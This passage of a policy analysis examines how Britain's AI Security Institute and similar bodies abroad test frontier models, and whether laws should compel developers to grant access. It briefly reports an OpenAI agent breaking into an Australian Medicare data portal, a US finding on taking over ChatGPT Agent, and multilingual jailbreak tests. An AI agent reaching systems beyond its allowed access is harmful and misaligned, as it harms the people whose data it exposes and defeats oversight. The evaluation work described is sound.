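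These additions could help Britain withstand an attack, but they would mostly place duties on operators of important services. The institute couldn't learn from a hospital's incident report what an unreleased model in San Francisco can do.

Burnham went further on 30 November, though in a different direction. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He then proposed four principles:

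- people keep control of AI at every level and can intervene when it goes wrong;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies;
- AI serves good purposes, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Burnham wants other countries to agree to these principles in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office announced that the institute would publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

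Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed many of those in the committee's report. The two sets overlap on incident reporting and independent checks, but none of the four principles gives anyone the power to obtain a model or halt its deployment. The G20 can't make law and works by consensus, so a compact would probably be a political declaration like the one from Bletchley Park. The committee wanted both British legislation and an international convention, and has asked for evidence on how to secure the convention in 2027.

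### Metreweli and Reynolds on the same weekend

On Saturday 5 December 2026, MI6's chief, Blaise Metreweli, called for independent testing of AI models before release. In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026* (Metreweli, 2026), she warned that increasingly available and autonomous tools could bring "unprecedented danger" to an already tense world. She addressed developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai", in Constantin's words, and proposed crisis hotlines with China.

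The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that such testing should not become a legal duty. He worried that Britain might legislate and find it had "lost access to the frontier models", according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). He thought no country could pass such a law alone, because AI development was largely a contest between the United States and China. He said that having rules and nobody to regulate would be as bad as having all the players and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reported his remark that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks disappear.

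Metreweli's appeal to developers doesn't directly contradict Reynolds's rejection of a statute. But Metreweli compared the testing she wanted with safety assessments in aviation and medicine, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Those assessments are compulsory in Britain. An airline can't carry passengers in an uncertified airliner, even if the manufacturer vouches for it. Her comparison therefore supports a legal duty better than it supports another voluntary promise.

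Reynolds seems to have narrowed the government's position. In September Narayan had written that ministers were considering every potential intervention. Business Quarter reported that Burnham still wanted to be able to introduce protections before international talks ended. A British law therefore remains possible, though a testing duty now looks less likely.

### Whether developers would keep products out of Britain

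Reynolds's fear has some basis in the European Union's experience. Google launched its Bard chatbot in Britain and the United States in March 2023 but not in the EU until July. Meta kept its social network Threads out of the EU for five months that year. In 2024 Meta decided not to release its new image-reading models in the EU, and Apple delayed a set of AI features on iPhones there until the following spring.

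These cases show that technology companies will hold back products when they dislike a law or are unsure how to comply with it. But the disputes were mainly about personal data and competition laws, which can require companies to change how a product works or open it to rivals. A duty to let government scientists test a model requires no change to the product.

The EU's AI Act offers a closer comparison. Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, and Google and Anthropic still released Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 in Europe that November. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for such models but didn't leave the market. The evidence is incomplete because the Commission could not yet enforce these duties. The EU also has a much bigger economy than Britain, so a developer might accept rules there that it wouldn't accept for Britain alone.

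Suppose a developer earns £100m a month in Britain. If tests delayed the British launch of a new model by a month, the developer would lose at most £100m, and probably far less because customers would keep paying for the old model. Leaving Britain would cost it £1.2bn a year, so it should accept the delay unless the law carries some larger cost, such as a heavy fine. If Britain accounted for 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, a single fine at the EU's maximum of 3% of that turnover would equal a year's British sales, and leaving might make sense.

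Britain is more likely to get models late than to lose them altogether. A month's delay would still matter, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. British companies and the people defending British networks would fall behind, while attackers abroad could already be using the new model. Ministers could avoid most of this by choosing an access law that doesn't delay launches.

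The American export controls of June 2026 and the White House's request in September also cut off access for British customers and testers, even though Britain had passed no law. Reynolds could plausibly reply that a statute would give Washington another reason to do so again, but he overstates how well the current arrangement protects access.

### Whether a British law can reach a model in California

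The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself wrote that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the best models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". Liam Byrne, its chair, nevertheless argues that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain, according to Constantin. Both are partly right, because Britain can't send inspectors into a laboratory in San Francisco, but it can require companies to hand over a model if they want to do business with British customers.

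Parliament can legislate about conduct abroad, but it must do so clearly. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the Serious Fraud Office's general power to demand documents did not cover papers held overseas by KBR, an American company that did not itself operate in Britain. The judges found no sign that Parliament had meant the power to reach that far. An access law would therefore need to state that it covers foreign developers and models stored on foreign servers.

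Enforcing such a law is harder. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring a demand for information under the Online Safety Act. 4chan refused to pay, and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. American courts don't usually enforce foreign governments' fines. But 4chan has little to lose in Britain, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have London offices and many British business customers. A British court could seize their assets or stop their sales in the country, so they would probably comply.

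Apple's dispute with the Home Office is a more worrying precedent for ministers. In early 2025 the Home Office reportedly used the Investigatory Powers Act to demand access to Apple customers' encrypted backups. Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption to British customers but kept selling them iPhones. American officials objected, and in August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Later reports described a new order limited to British users. Although the Act applies to companies abroad, that did not settle the dispute, because the American government supported Apple.

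An access law could fail if Britain ordered a developer to hand over a model and the United States banned its export. The developer would almost certainly obey the country where it keeps its staff and servers, and a British court might be reluctant to punish it for following a binding American order.

British law has the least power over a Chinese developer that publishes its model's parameters and does no business in Britain. Parliament could restrict British companies from hosting or using the model, but someone could still download it elsewhere and use it against a British target. Metreweli wanted independent testing to cover open-weight models too, and an international agreement has a clear advantage over a British law for these models.

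### Whether compulsion would spoil cooperation

The think tank objected to making the institute a regulator mainly because it thought the institute would lose its position as a trusted technical body. According to Constantin, *The Guardian* reported that officials fear the institute could lose its early access to American models even if the regulator were a new body. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

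A law can require a developer to supply a model, but it can't easily make the developer's engineers as helpful as those at OpenAI and Anthropic have been. A resentful developer could hand over the model on the last permitted day, answer only the questions the statute required it to answer, and have lawyers check every reply. The institute might then test more models but find fewer flaws in each.

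Experience in other industries suggests that a public body can have legal powers and still get voluntary cooperation. British air accident investigators can demand evidence, yet pilots also report their own mistakes through a confidential scheme. Drug companies pay the medicines regulator for advice on trials, even though it can refuse to license the drug. But airlines and drug companies need their regulators' approval over the long term, and an American AI developer may care less about British approval.

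The risk to cooperation depends on how the findings are used. If the institute could fine a company for a flaw that the company's own engineers had pointed out, they would probably stop pointing out flaws. Air accident investigators avoid this problem by not apportioning blame. Parliament could similarly bar fines for flaws that companies disclose voluntarily. It could also let the institute keep working under its existing agreements and use its legal power only when a developer refuses access, much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

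Some developers may not resent a law. Burnham told MPs that people in the industry had said intervention was needed, and that he had been talking to the leading companies, including Anthropic. But those people may have meant international rules that also bind their competitors, and a developer that wants such rules could still object to a separate British duty.

### September 2026 under each design

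A right of access would have had the best chance of getting Mythos 5.1 to the institute at a modest cost, but only if the law covered any model underlying a British product. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a law limited to products sold in Britain would not have covered it. The broader wording would have, because the public version, Fable 5.1, was the same model with stronger safeguards.

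With that wording, Anthropic would probably have supplied the model unless the US government had forbidden it. The White House's later request to hold back new models had no legal force, so a duty under British law would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a respectable reason to decline. The administration could then have issued an export control order, as it had in June, which would have made the British law ineffective. But it might have been less willing to act so openly and formally against an ally.

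The regulator ControlAI proposes could have threatened to keep Fable 5.1 and the models launched on 22 September off the British market. Ministers would have been very unlikely to welcome such a threat on the day Burnham met Trump in New York. If the regulator had carried it out, American organisations would still have had Mythos 5.1, and Britain would have lost the products Reynolds wants to keep.

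An independent institute without legal powers would not have obtained more models. It could have announced on 1 September that Anthropic had withheld one, about a week before the public learned of it from the *Financial Times*. Earlier publicity might have put some pressure on Anthropic, although the company did not change its decision when the story came out.

A separate regulator with a right of access would have faced the same American obstacles as the institute. It would also have struggled to use its power to halt sales, because without testing the models it would have had little evidence that they were dangerous. Parliament could solve this by requiring developers to prove that their models are safe before release, a requirement whose absence was the committee's fifth gap. Under such a rule, the regulator could have blocked Fable 5.1 in Britain for lack of proof, at the risk of a serious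 dispute with Washington.

Of the proposed designs, only an international agreement could have bound the White House, and only if the United States had joined. Even then, an agreement based on Burnham's principles would not have been enough. They call for independent experts to check how developers manage risks, but don't require any of those experts to be British. American organisations had been able to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, so Anthropic could have claimed to comply while still refusing the institute. To change what happened in September, the agreement would have had to give each country a right to test the models behind products sold there.

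## What other countries have copied

A government needs people who can run tests before a right to test the models behind products sold in its country is of much use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up bodies resembling the British institute, often with British help. That number is probably a little high. The international network that connects these bodies has ten members, including Britain itself, the European Union, and Kenya, which joined without an institute of its own. India has an institute but isn't a member.

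Most of these governments, like Britain, gave their institutes no legal powers. That was easy to copy, but very few have matched the British institute's early access to models, which depends on developers' cooperation.

### Six parts of the British model

A government can adopt some parts of the British arrangement without the others:

- A technical team in government. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have built one or are building it. France and India rely mainly on scientists in existing laboratories and universities.
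- Freedom over pay. A finance ministry has to agree to this, and other parts of the civil service may resent it.
- Early access to models. Only the American body, CAISI, has a substantial public record of testing leading models before release, apart from the British institute.
- Shared software. Any government can download Inspect, so this is the easiest part to copy.
- Grants. The Canadian institute funds university scientists through CIFAR, a research charity.
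- The absence of legal power. Araujo, Fort and Guest compared the first three institutes, those of Britain, the United States and Japan, in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). They found that all three were technical government bodies without regulatory powers.

Pay rules probably matter less than they seem to. IFP, an American think tank, puts the top of the standard federal pay scale in Washington at $195,200 and argues that CAISI should pay senior researchers more. The British institute's largest packages were worth roughly the same, at about £145,000 including its special allowance. But CAISI also has to compete with AI companies that pay more in San Francisco than in London.

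### How the institutes compare

| Body | Set up | Staff or budget | Legal basis | Tests of unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | Over 100 technical staff, £66m a year | No statute | Yes |
| United States (CAISI) | November 2023 | About $15m in 2026 | No statute, part of a standards agency | Yes |
| European AI Office | Early 2024 | About 140 staff planned | EU AI Act | None known |
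| Japan | February 2024 | About 30 staff in late 2025 | No statute, part of a public IT agency | None known |
| Singapore | May 2024 | About A$11m a year | No statute, a university centre | None known |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50m over five years | No statute, part of a ministry | None known |
| South Korea | November 2024 | About 30 staff planned | Named in an AI law, but can't demand models | None known |
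| France | January 2025 | Staff of existing agencies | No statute, a partnership of public bodies | None known |
| India | January 2025 | Mostly partner universities | No statute | None known |
| Australia | November 2025 | A$29.9m over four years | No statute yet, part of a ministry | None known |

Governments and developers sometimes keep tests secret, so "none known" doesn't mean that there were none.

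### Jurisdiction without much money in the United States

Most leading developers are American, which gives CAISI an advantage that other countries can't copy. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov. That total isn't comparable with the British count of more than 30 models, because testers can evaluate one model several times. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none.

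The American center, CAISI, has much less money than the British institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) put British funding at almost six times the American figure and British staff at more than three times. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported an eightfold funding gap. The two figures are compatible because Transformer included a government loan as well as CAISI's annual $10m from Congress.

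IFP estimated that CAISI needs $26m a year for a minimal version of its work and $84m to do everything the Trump administration has asked of it. The larger sum is close to the British budget but would be small for Washington: IFP calculated that the United States would have to spend $850m a year to match Britain as a share of government spending. The $850m figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, however, because testing a model costs about the same whatever the size of the country.

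Political interference has probably damaged CAISI more than its small budget has. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The next director resigned within months, and by November the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, was also its acting director.

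In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd raised reports of the ban with two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The ban can't have been complete, because CAISI's joint assessment with the British institute of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, came out in July. The administration may therefore have been protecting American companies in particular, though nobody has confirmed this.

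CAISI also had little influence over the government's biggest decisions on models that summer. It seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable days before the administration imposed export controls on them, but Transformer found that the test results hardly affected the outcome. The president's advisers and cabinet members settled the matter among themselves, even though the Commerce Department contained both the testers and the officials who could restrict exports.

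By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It was also planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News reported hopes that being closer to the president would bring CAISI more money and prominence, but also fears that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The British institute's own move to the Cabinet Office carries a similar risk, though Burnham hasn't stopped it from publishing.

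Some members of Congress want to write CAISI's duties into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act would do that and raise CAISI's funding to $20m, Transformer reported. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100m and have CAISI license private auditors, whom frontier developers would have to use. Neither had become law when Transformer wrote about them.

### Different specialities in Japan, Singapore and South Korea

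In February 2024, three months after Britain, Japan founded its institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that already dealt with software and cyber security. The Japanese institute has written guides to testing and red-teaming for companies. It had about 30 staff in late 2025, when the government said it wanted to double that number and eventually match Britain's total of about 200. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with it in October 2025, but no published test of an unreleased model seems to have followed.

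In May 2024 Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which had opened two years earlier. The centre spends about A$11m a year, according to ADM+S, an Australian research body. That is enough for specialised work but not to match the British institute in cyber, biology and every other area it covers.

The Singaporean institute has specialised in testing complete AI systems, such as a bank's customer service assistant, instead of the models behind them. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Singaporean paper on the subject, which covers how to build realistic test environments and when to use human markers. Specialising in this way is sensible for a small country, because a bank can let testers examine its own assistant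 without their needing early access to a model from a developer in California. These tests may reveal that the assistant leaks customers' details, but they won't give early warning that the next model can hack into banks.

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside a state electronics laboratory, and the following month parliament passed an AI law that gives it a statutory footing. Under the law, which took effect in January 2026, developers of models above a computing threshold must manage the risks and report to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30m won, or roughly £15,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The law makes the Korean institute harder to abolish than the British one, but it doesn't make it easier for the institute to get a model from OpenAI.

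### Scientists without a large institute in Canada, France and India

Canada has many of the researchers a testing body would want. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the work behind modern AI there, and the Toronto company Cohere builds language models. But the Canadian institute has C$50m over five years, and some of that goes to university research. Canada seems to have used its institute mainly to support scientists who already had jobs, which is cheaper than hiring testers from AI companies.

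France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) brings together the state's cyber security agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a team of government data scientists. It is not a separate legal entity. This avoids duplication, but each scientist still works for one of these bodies, which has other priorities.

INESIA wrote the network's advice for evaluators with limited resources. It recommends that they first identify whose decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, then start with quick tests and do deeper ones only if they see signs of a problem. The advice is good for any tester with a week to examine a model, including those at the British institute.

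India's institute coordinates work at universities and other organisations. The government gave the wider programme on safe AI only about 200m rupees (less than £2m) from its much larger AI budget. Indian officials have concentrated on harms such as bias and deepfakes, and on how well AI works in Indian languages. British results are a poor substitute for testing in these areas, because the British institute tests mostly in English and studies other dangers.

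### The European AI Office as a contrast

The European AI Office has the legal powers that these institutes lack, but it needs many of the same skills. It has bought some of these through a tender of about €9m for outside help in assessing dangers such as cyber-attacks and loss of control. It also works with the institutes. In July 2025 it was one of three network members that ran cyber tests on AI agents in a joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

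The duties on developers hadn't yet begun to apply at that point, but the other institutes were willing to share methods with a future regulator. This suggests that a testing body can have legal powers without being isolated from its counterparts abroad. Developers may still talk less freely to the AI Office than they do to the British institute.

### Australia, the newest institute

At the Seoul summit of May 2024, Australia promised to create an institute, but it didn't announce one until 25 November 2025. The minister responsible expected it to be running early in 2026, according to the Office of Senator Tim Ayres. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released a set-up plan that listed establishing a testing capability among the tasks for December, the first month of work. But in late May the department still described the institute as "currently being established"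 in its *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

Ayres told senators that the government was modelling the Australian institute on the British and Canadian ones. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget* that it would stay inside a ministry and advise rather than regulate. The institute replaced a planned advisory body that was supposed to develop mandatory rules for AI. Australia had therefore switched to the British approach of building expertise before making law.

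The Australian institute has a much smaller budget than the British one. It has A$29.9m over four years, an average of about A$7.5m a year, with A$3.5m for the first financial year. Dudley-Nicholson gave the British institute's budget as A$120m a year, which is 16 times the Australian average. Britain has about two and a half times as many people as Australia, so it spends more than six times as much per person.

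IFP estimated that a technical specialist in the American government costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, Australia's A$7.5m (roughly US$5m) would pay for about 14 specialists and leave nothing for computing. Australian salaries are lower, so the real number might be 20 or more, but the team will still be small.

Partnerships can make up for some of this. Anthropic signed a memorandum with the Australian government that covers sharing its findings on its models' abilities and joint safety evaluations, according to Digital Watch's *Australia and Anthropic deepen AI safety cooperation*. It is more specific than Britain's memorandum with the company, perhaps because Britain was already testing Anthropic's models and had less need to put that in writing.

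In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to share information on AI's abilities and risks, to do research together and to support the international network. MLex's *UK, Australia announce AI security partnership* (2026) reported that they would also exchange staff. The exchanges may be the most useful part, because a tester who spends six months in London will learn things that aren't in any manual, such as when to suspect that a failed test is the software's fault. The Australian department's overview doesn't mention access to unreleased models, although according to AISI, Britain's 2024 agreement with the United States did.

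Australia then changed course again. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an online portal for data on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't hear about it until September. On 10 November Anthony Albanese's government announced plans for an AI safety regulator, with "significant penalties" for companies that refuse independent checks of their models or are slow to report cyber security incidents. The Australian institute would carry out the checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

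If parliament passes such a law, Australia will have the legal backing that Britain has put off for years, with a sixteenth of the budget. In *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, White listed the proposed duties as including security controls, published safety frameworks, prompt incident reports and outside evaluation. It isn't clear whether testers could examine models before release or only once Australians can use them. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked of those who would do the checking, "Where are those people in the plan?"

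A developer could obey the Australian law by supplying a model that nobody in Canberra had time to test properly, but the threat of a fine might at least get developers to supply their models. Australia's experience will also help show whether Jonathan Reynolds is right to fear that Britain would lose access to frontier models if it passed a law. Australia is a rich, English-speaking ally with a smaller market than Britain's. If developers accept compulsory testing there, it will be harder to argue that they would leave Britain over the same requirement.

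### What might decide who gets early access

Five advantages could explain Britain's access: starting early, spending a lot, having researchers nearby, hosting a major developer and being trusted in Washington. Only two of the ten bodies in the table have a public record of testing leading models before release, which is too few to separate these causes with any confidence. A country that has access without one of these advantages does at least show that the advantage isn't strictly required.

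Japan started early but has no comparable record, so an early start isn't enough by itself. It also isn't necessary for getting a promise, since Australia began two years late and had a memorandum with Anthropic about four months after announcing its institute.

Each new institute adds less than the one before, however. In the earlier invented example, where each team independently finds 60% of a model's serious flaws, a third team would raise the total from 84% to 93.6% (1 − 0.4³), a gain of almost ten percentage points. A tenth team would add less than 0.02 points. The developer's work doesn't shrink in the same way, because each team needs accounts, explanations and legal agreements, so Nick Clegg had a point when he objected on Meta's behalf to satisfying testers in every country. A tenth institute needs to offer something the first nine can't, such as tests in a language their staff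 don't speak.

Access doesn't depend on a large budget either, since CAISI gets it on about $15m a year. But money probably affects what testers find once they have access. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Yet CAISI discovered how to take over ChatGPT Agent in 2025, when its budget was no larger, so a small team can evidently find a serious flaw, even if it can't test every model in every dangerous subject.

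It is hard to separate the effect of having researchers from the effect of having money. Canada has plenty of AI scientists but lacks the budget to bring many of them into government. Britain had both the scientists and the budget, and it could also recruit from Google DeepMind in London, an advantage few countries have. Australia's experience will show how far a government can get by training people and borrowing them from abroad.

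Hosting a developer is of limited help. France has Mistral, and South Korea has Naver and LG, but no institute in either country is known to have tested those companies' models before release. Such tests would also teach the institutes nothing about Claude or GPT. Australia has no frontier developer but got a promise from Anthropic. Hosting a developer can also make a government protective of it. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued against binding EU rules on the models behind general-purpose AI, while Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were hoping to catch up with American companies.

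Washington's trust looks like the closest thing to a requirement for voluntary access, since the White House was able to interrupt even Britain's. But it isn't enough. Canada and Australia belong to the same intelligence alliance as Britain and the United States, and neither is known to have tested an unreleased model. A country that passes a law may also lose some of that trust. CAISSI is the American body that the Australian institute would most want to work with, and its mandate, published on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It is therefore instructed to resist the sort of law Australia is planning, if Washington considers it burdensome.

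The EU is the main example of a government trying to get access to models without depending on American goodwill. It has relied on its law and the size of its market. A country of 27 million people can copy the law, but it doesn't have a market of that size.

### The international network

Governments can also pool their work instead of each building a full institute. In November 2024, some launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Germany is represented only through the EU, though it signed a joint statement with the British institute in June 2026.

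The members narrowed the network's purpose at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. They dropped "safety institutes" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* described this as a change of mandate as well as name. Britain became the network's coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

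The new title suited the Trump administration, which had already removed "safety" from the name of its own institute. NIST wrote in February 2026 that CAISI would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests". That need not harm the network's scientific work, because American companies and foreign governments both benefit from tests that measure what they are supposed to. But a network that includes the United States is unlikely to recommend making such tests compulsory.

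In July 2026 the network's members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to best practice, which is meant for private testers and others outside government. It covers choosing benchmarks, getting the best performance out of a model, keeping logs and making two sets of results comparable. The guide came 20 months after the network's launch, which is quick for an agreement among ten governments, though slow compared with the pace of model development.

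### What the joint tests found

The members have published three joint testing exercises. In the first, a trial in November 2024, several institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, on several languages and on whether it made things up when summarising a text. They learned that small differences in how each team set up a test could change the scores, so they would have to agree on the details before comparing results.

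The second exercise, presented in February 2025, examined whether safeguards work in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The teams tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime, and had both people and a language model mark the answers.

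Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The teams also found that they couldn't rely on a language model to mark answers in every language without human checks. No single institute could easily have done this work, because few have fluent speakers of Telugu and Kiswahili who also know how to judge a harmful answer.

The exercise was still small for the number of things it measured. If the teams spread 6,000 prompts evenly, each language had about 600, or 120 for each of five types of harm. If a model responded safely to 90% of those 120, the standard error would be about 2.7 percentage points (√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 120)). A gap of less than about eight points between two languages on one type of harm could therefore be due to chance, although using the same questions in each language should make the comparison a little more precise.

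The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents. One part dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another with cyber security, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The teams focused on how to run such tests rather than on ranking the models. That was reasonable at the time, but a minister can learn little from the exercise about which agents are dangerous.

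The United States was not among the nine participants AISI named in the third exercise, and it is also missing from the Australian department's account of the second. It has the most frontier developers, but it seems to have stayed out of the network's two largest tests, though it helped lead the first exercise and hosted the San Diego meeting. Kenya's participation in both tests is perhaps the best argument for pooling, because it let a country without an institute contribute its knowledge of a language and learn how the others test models.

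All three exercises used models that were already available rather than unreleased frontier models. This let ten governments work together without asking a developer to trust them all with confidential information, but it also meant that nobody got an early warning.

### Whether one country can rely on another's tests

A small country already gets many of the benefits of British testing for free. Officials in Nairobi could read the institute's main findings on GPT-6 Astra on the day the model was released, at the same time as officials in London outside the institute's circle of contacts. Early access would have given Kenya a few more days' notice of what the model could do, but this would have helped only if Kenya had people ready to use those days to protect its networks.

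The findings that the institute withholds are harder to share. The Canadian institute has argued for as much openness as possible, with "selective disclosure". Testers would explain what a test was for and how they ran it, but withhold the most sensitive material, such as a working jailbreak or questions about making a pathogen. That would often be enough. A health ministry deciding whether to use a model needs to know that its safeguards failed and how hard the testers had to work to break them, but it doesn't need the jailbreak itself.

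Another government would have to take the British institute's result on trust, because it can't repeat the test without the questions. If the developer has since changed the model, it can't repeat the test at all. The institute could share the full details in confidence with a counterpart in a friendly country, but the developer might object, since it agreed to show its model to Britain and not to every government Britain trusts. The institute's access agreements are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how much they let it pass on.

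Governments have solved a similar problem for security products such as smart cards and firewalls. Under an arrangement called the Common Criteria, more than 30 countries recognise certificates issued by approved bodies in some of those countries. A laboratory tests the product, and other countries see a report but not the maker's secrets. They accept the certificate because they have agreed on the method and inspect one another's certification schemes. Some members issue no certificates and use those of other members. A country without an AI institute might want to do the same.

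Copying this for frontier models would be difficult. Certifying a product can take months, by which time a developer may have replaced the model twice, and the British institute refuses to certify anything. The network's members would also need to inspect one another's testing, which the United States might not allow. They could start smaller, by agreeing on one set of cyber tests and letting another member's experts watch a team run them. Canada or Singapore would then find it easier to accept a British result.

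Countries that rely on British results would also all lose their early warning at the same time if the White House again told American developers to withhold new models from the institute. Hiring more testers in other capitals wouldn't remove this risk. The objection in September was to foreign testers seeing American models first, so a second institute in Canada or Japan would probably meet the same objection. Only a country with its own legal power over developers could offer some protection, and only if it also had people able to test the models they handed over.
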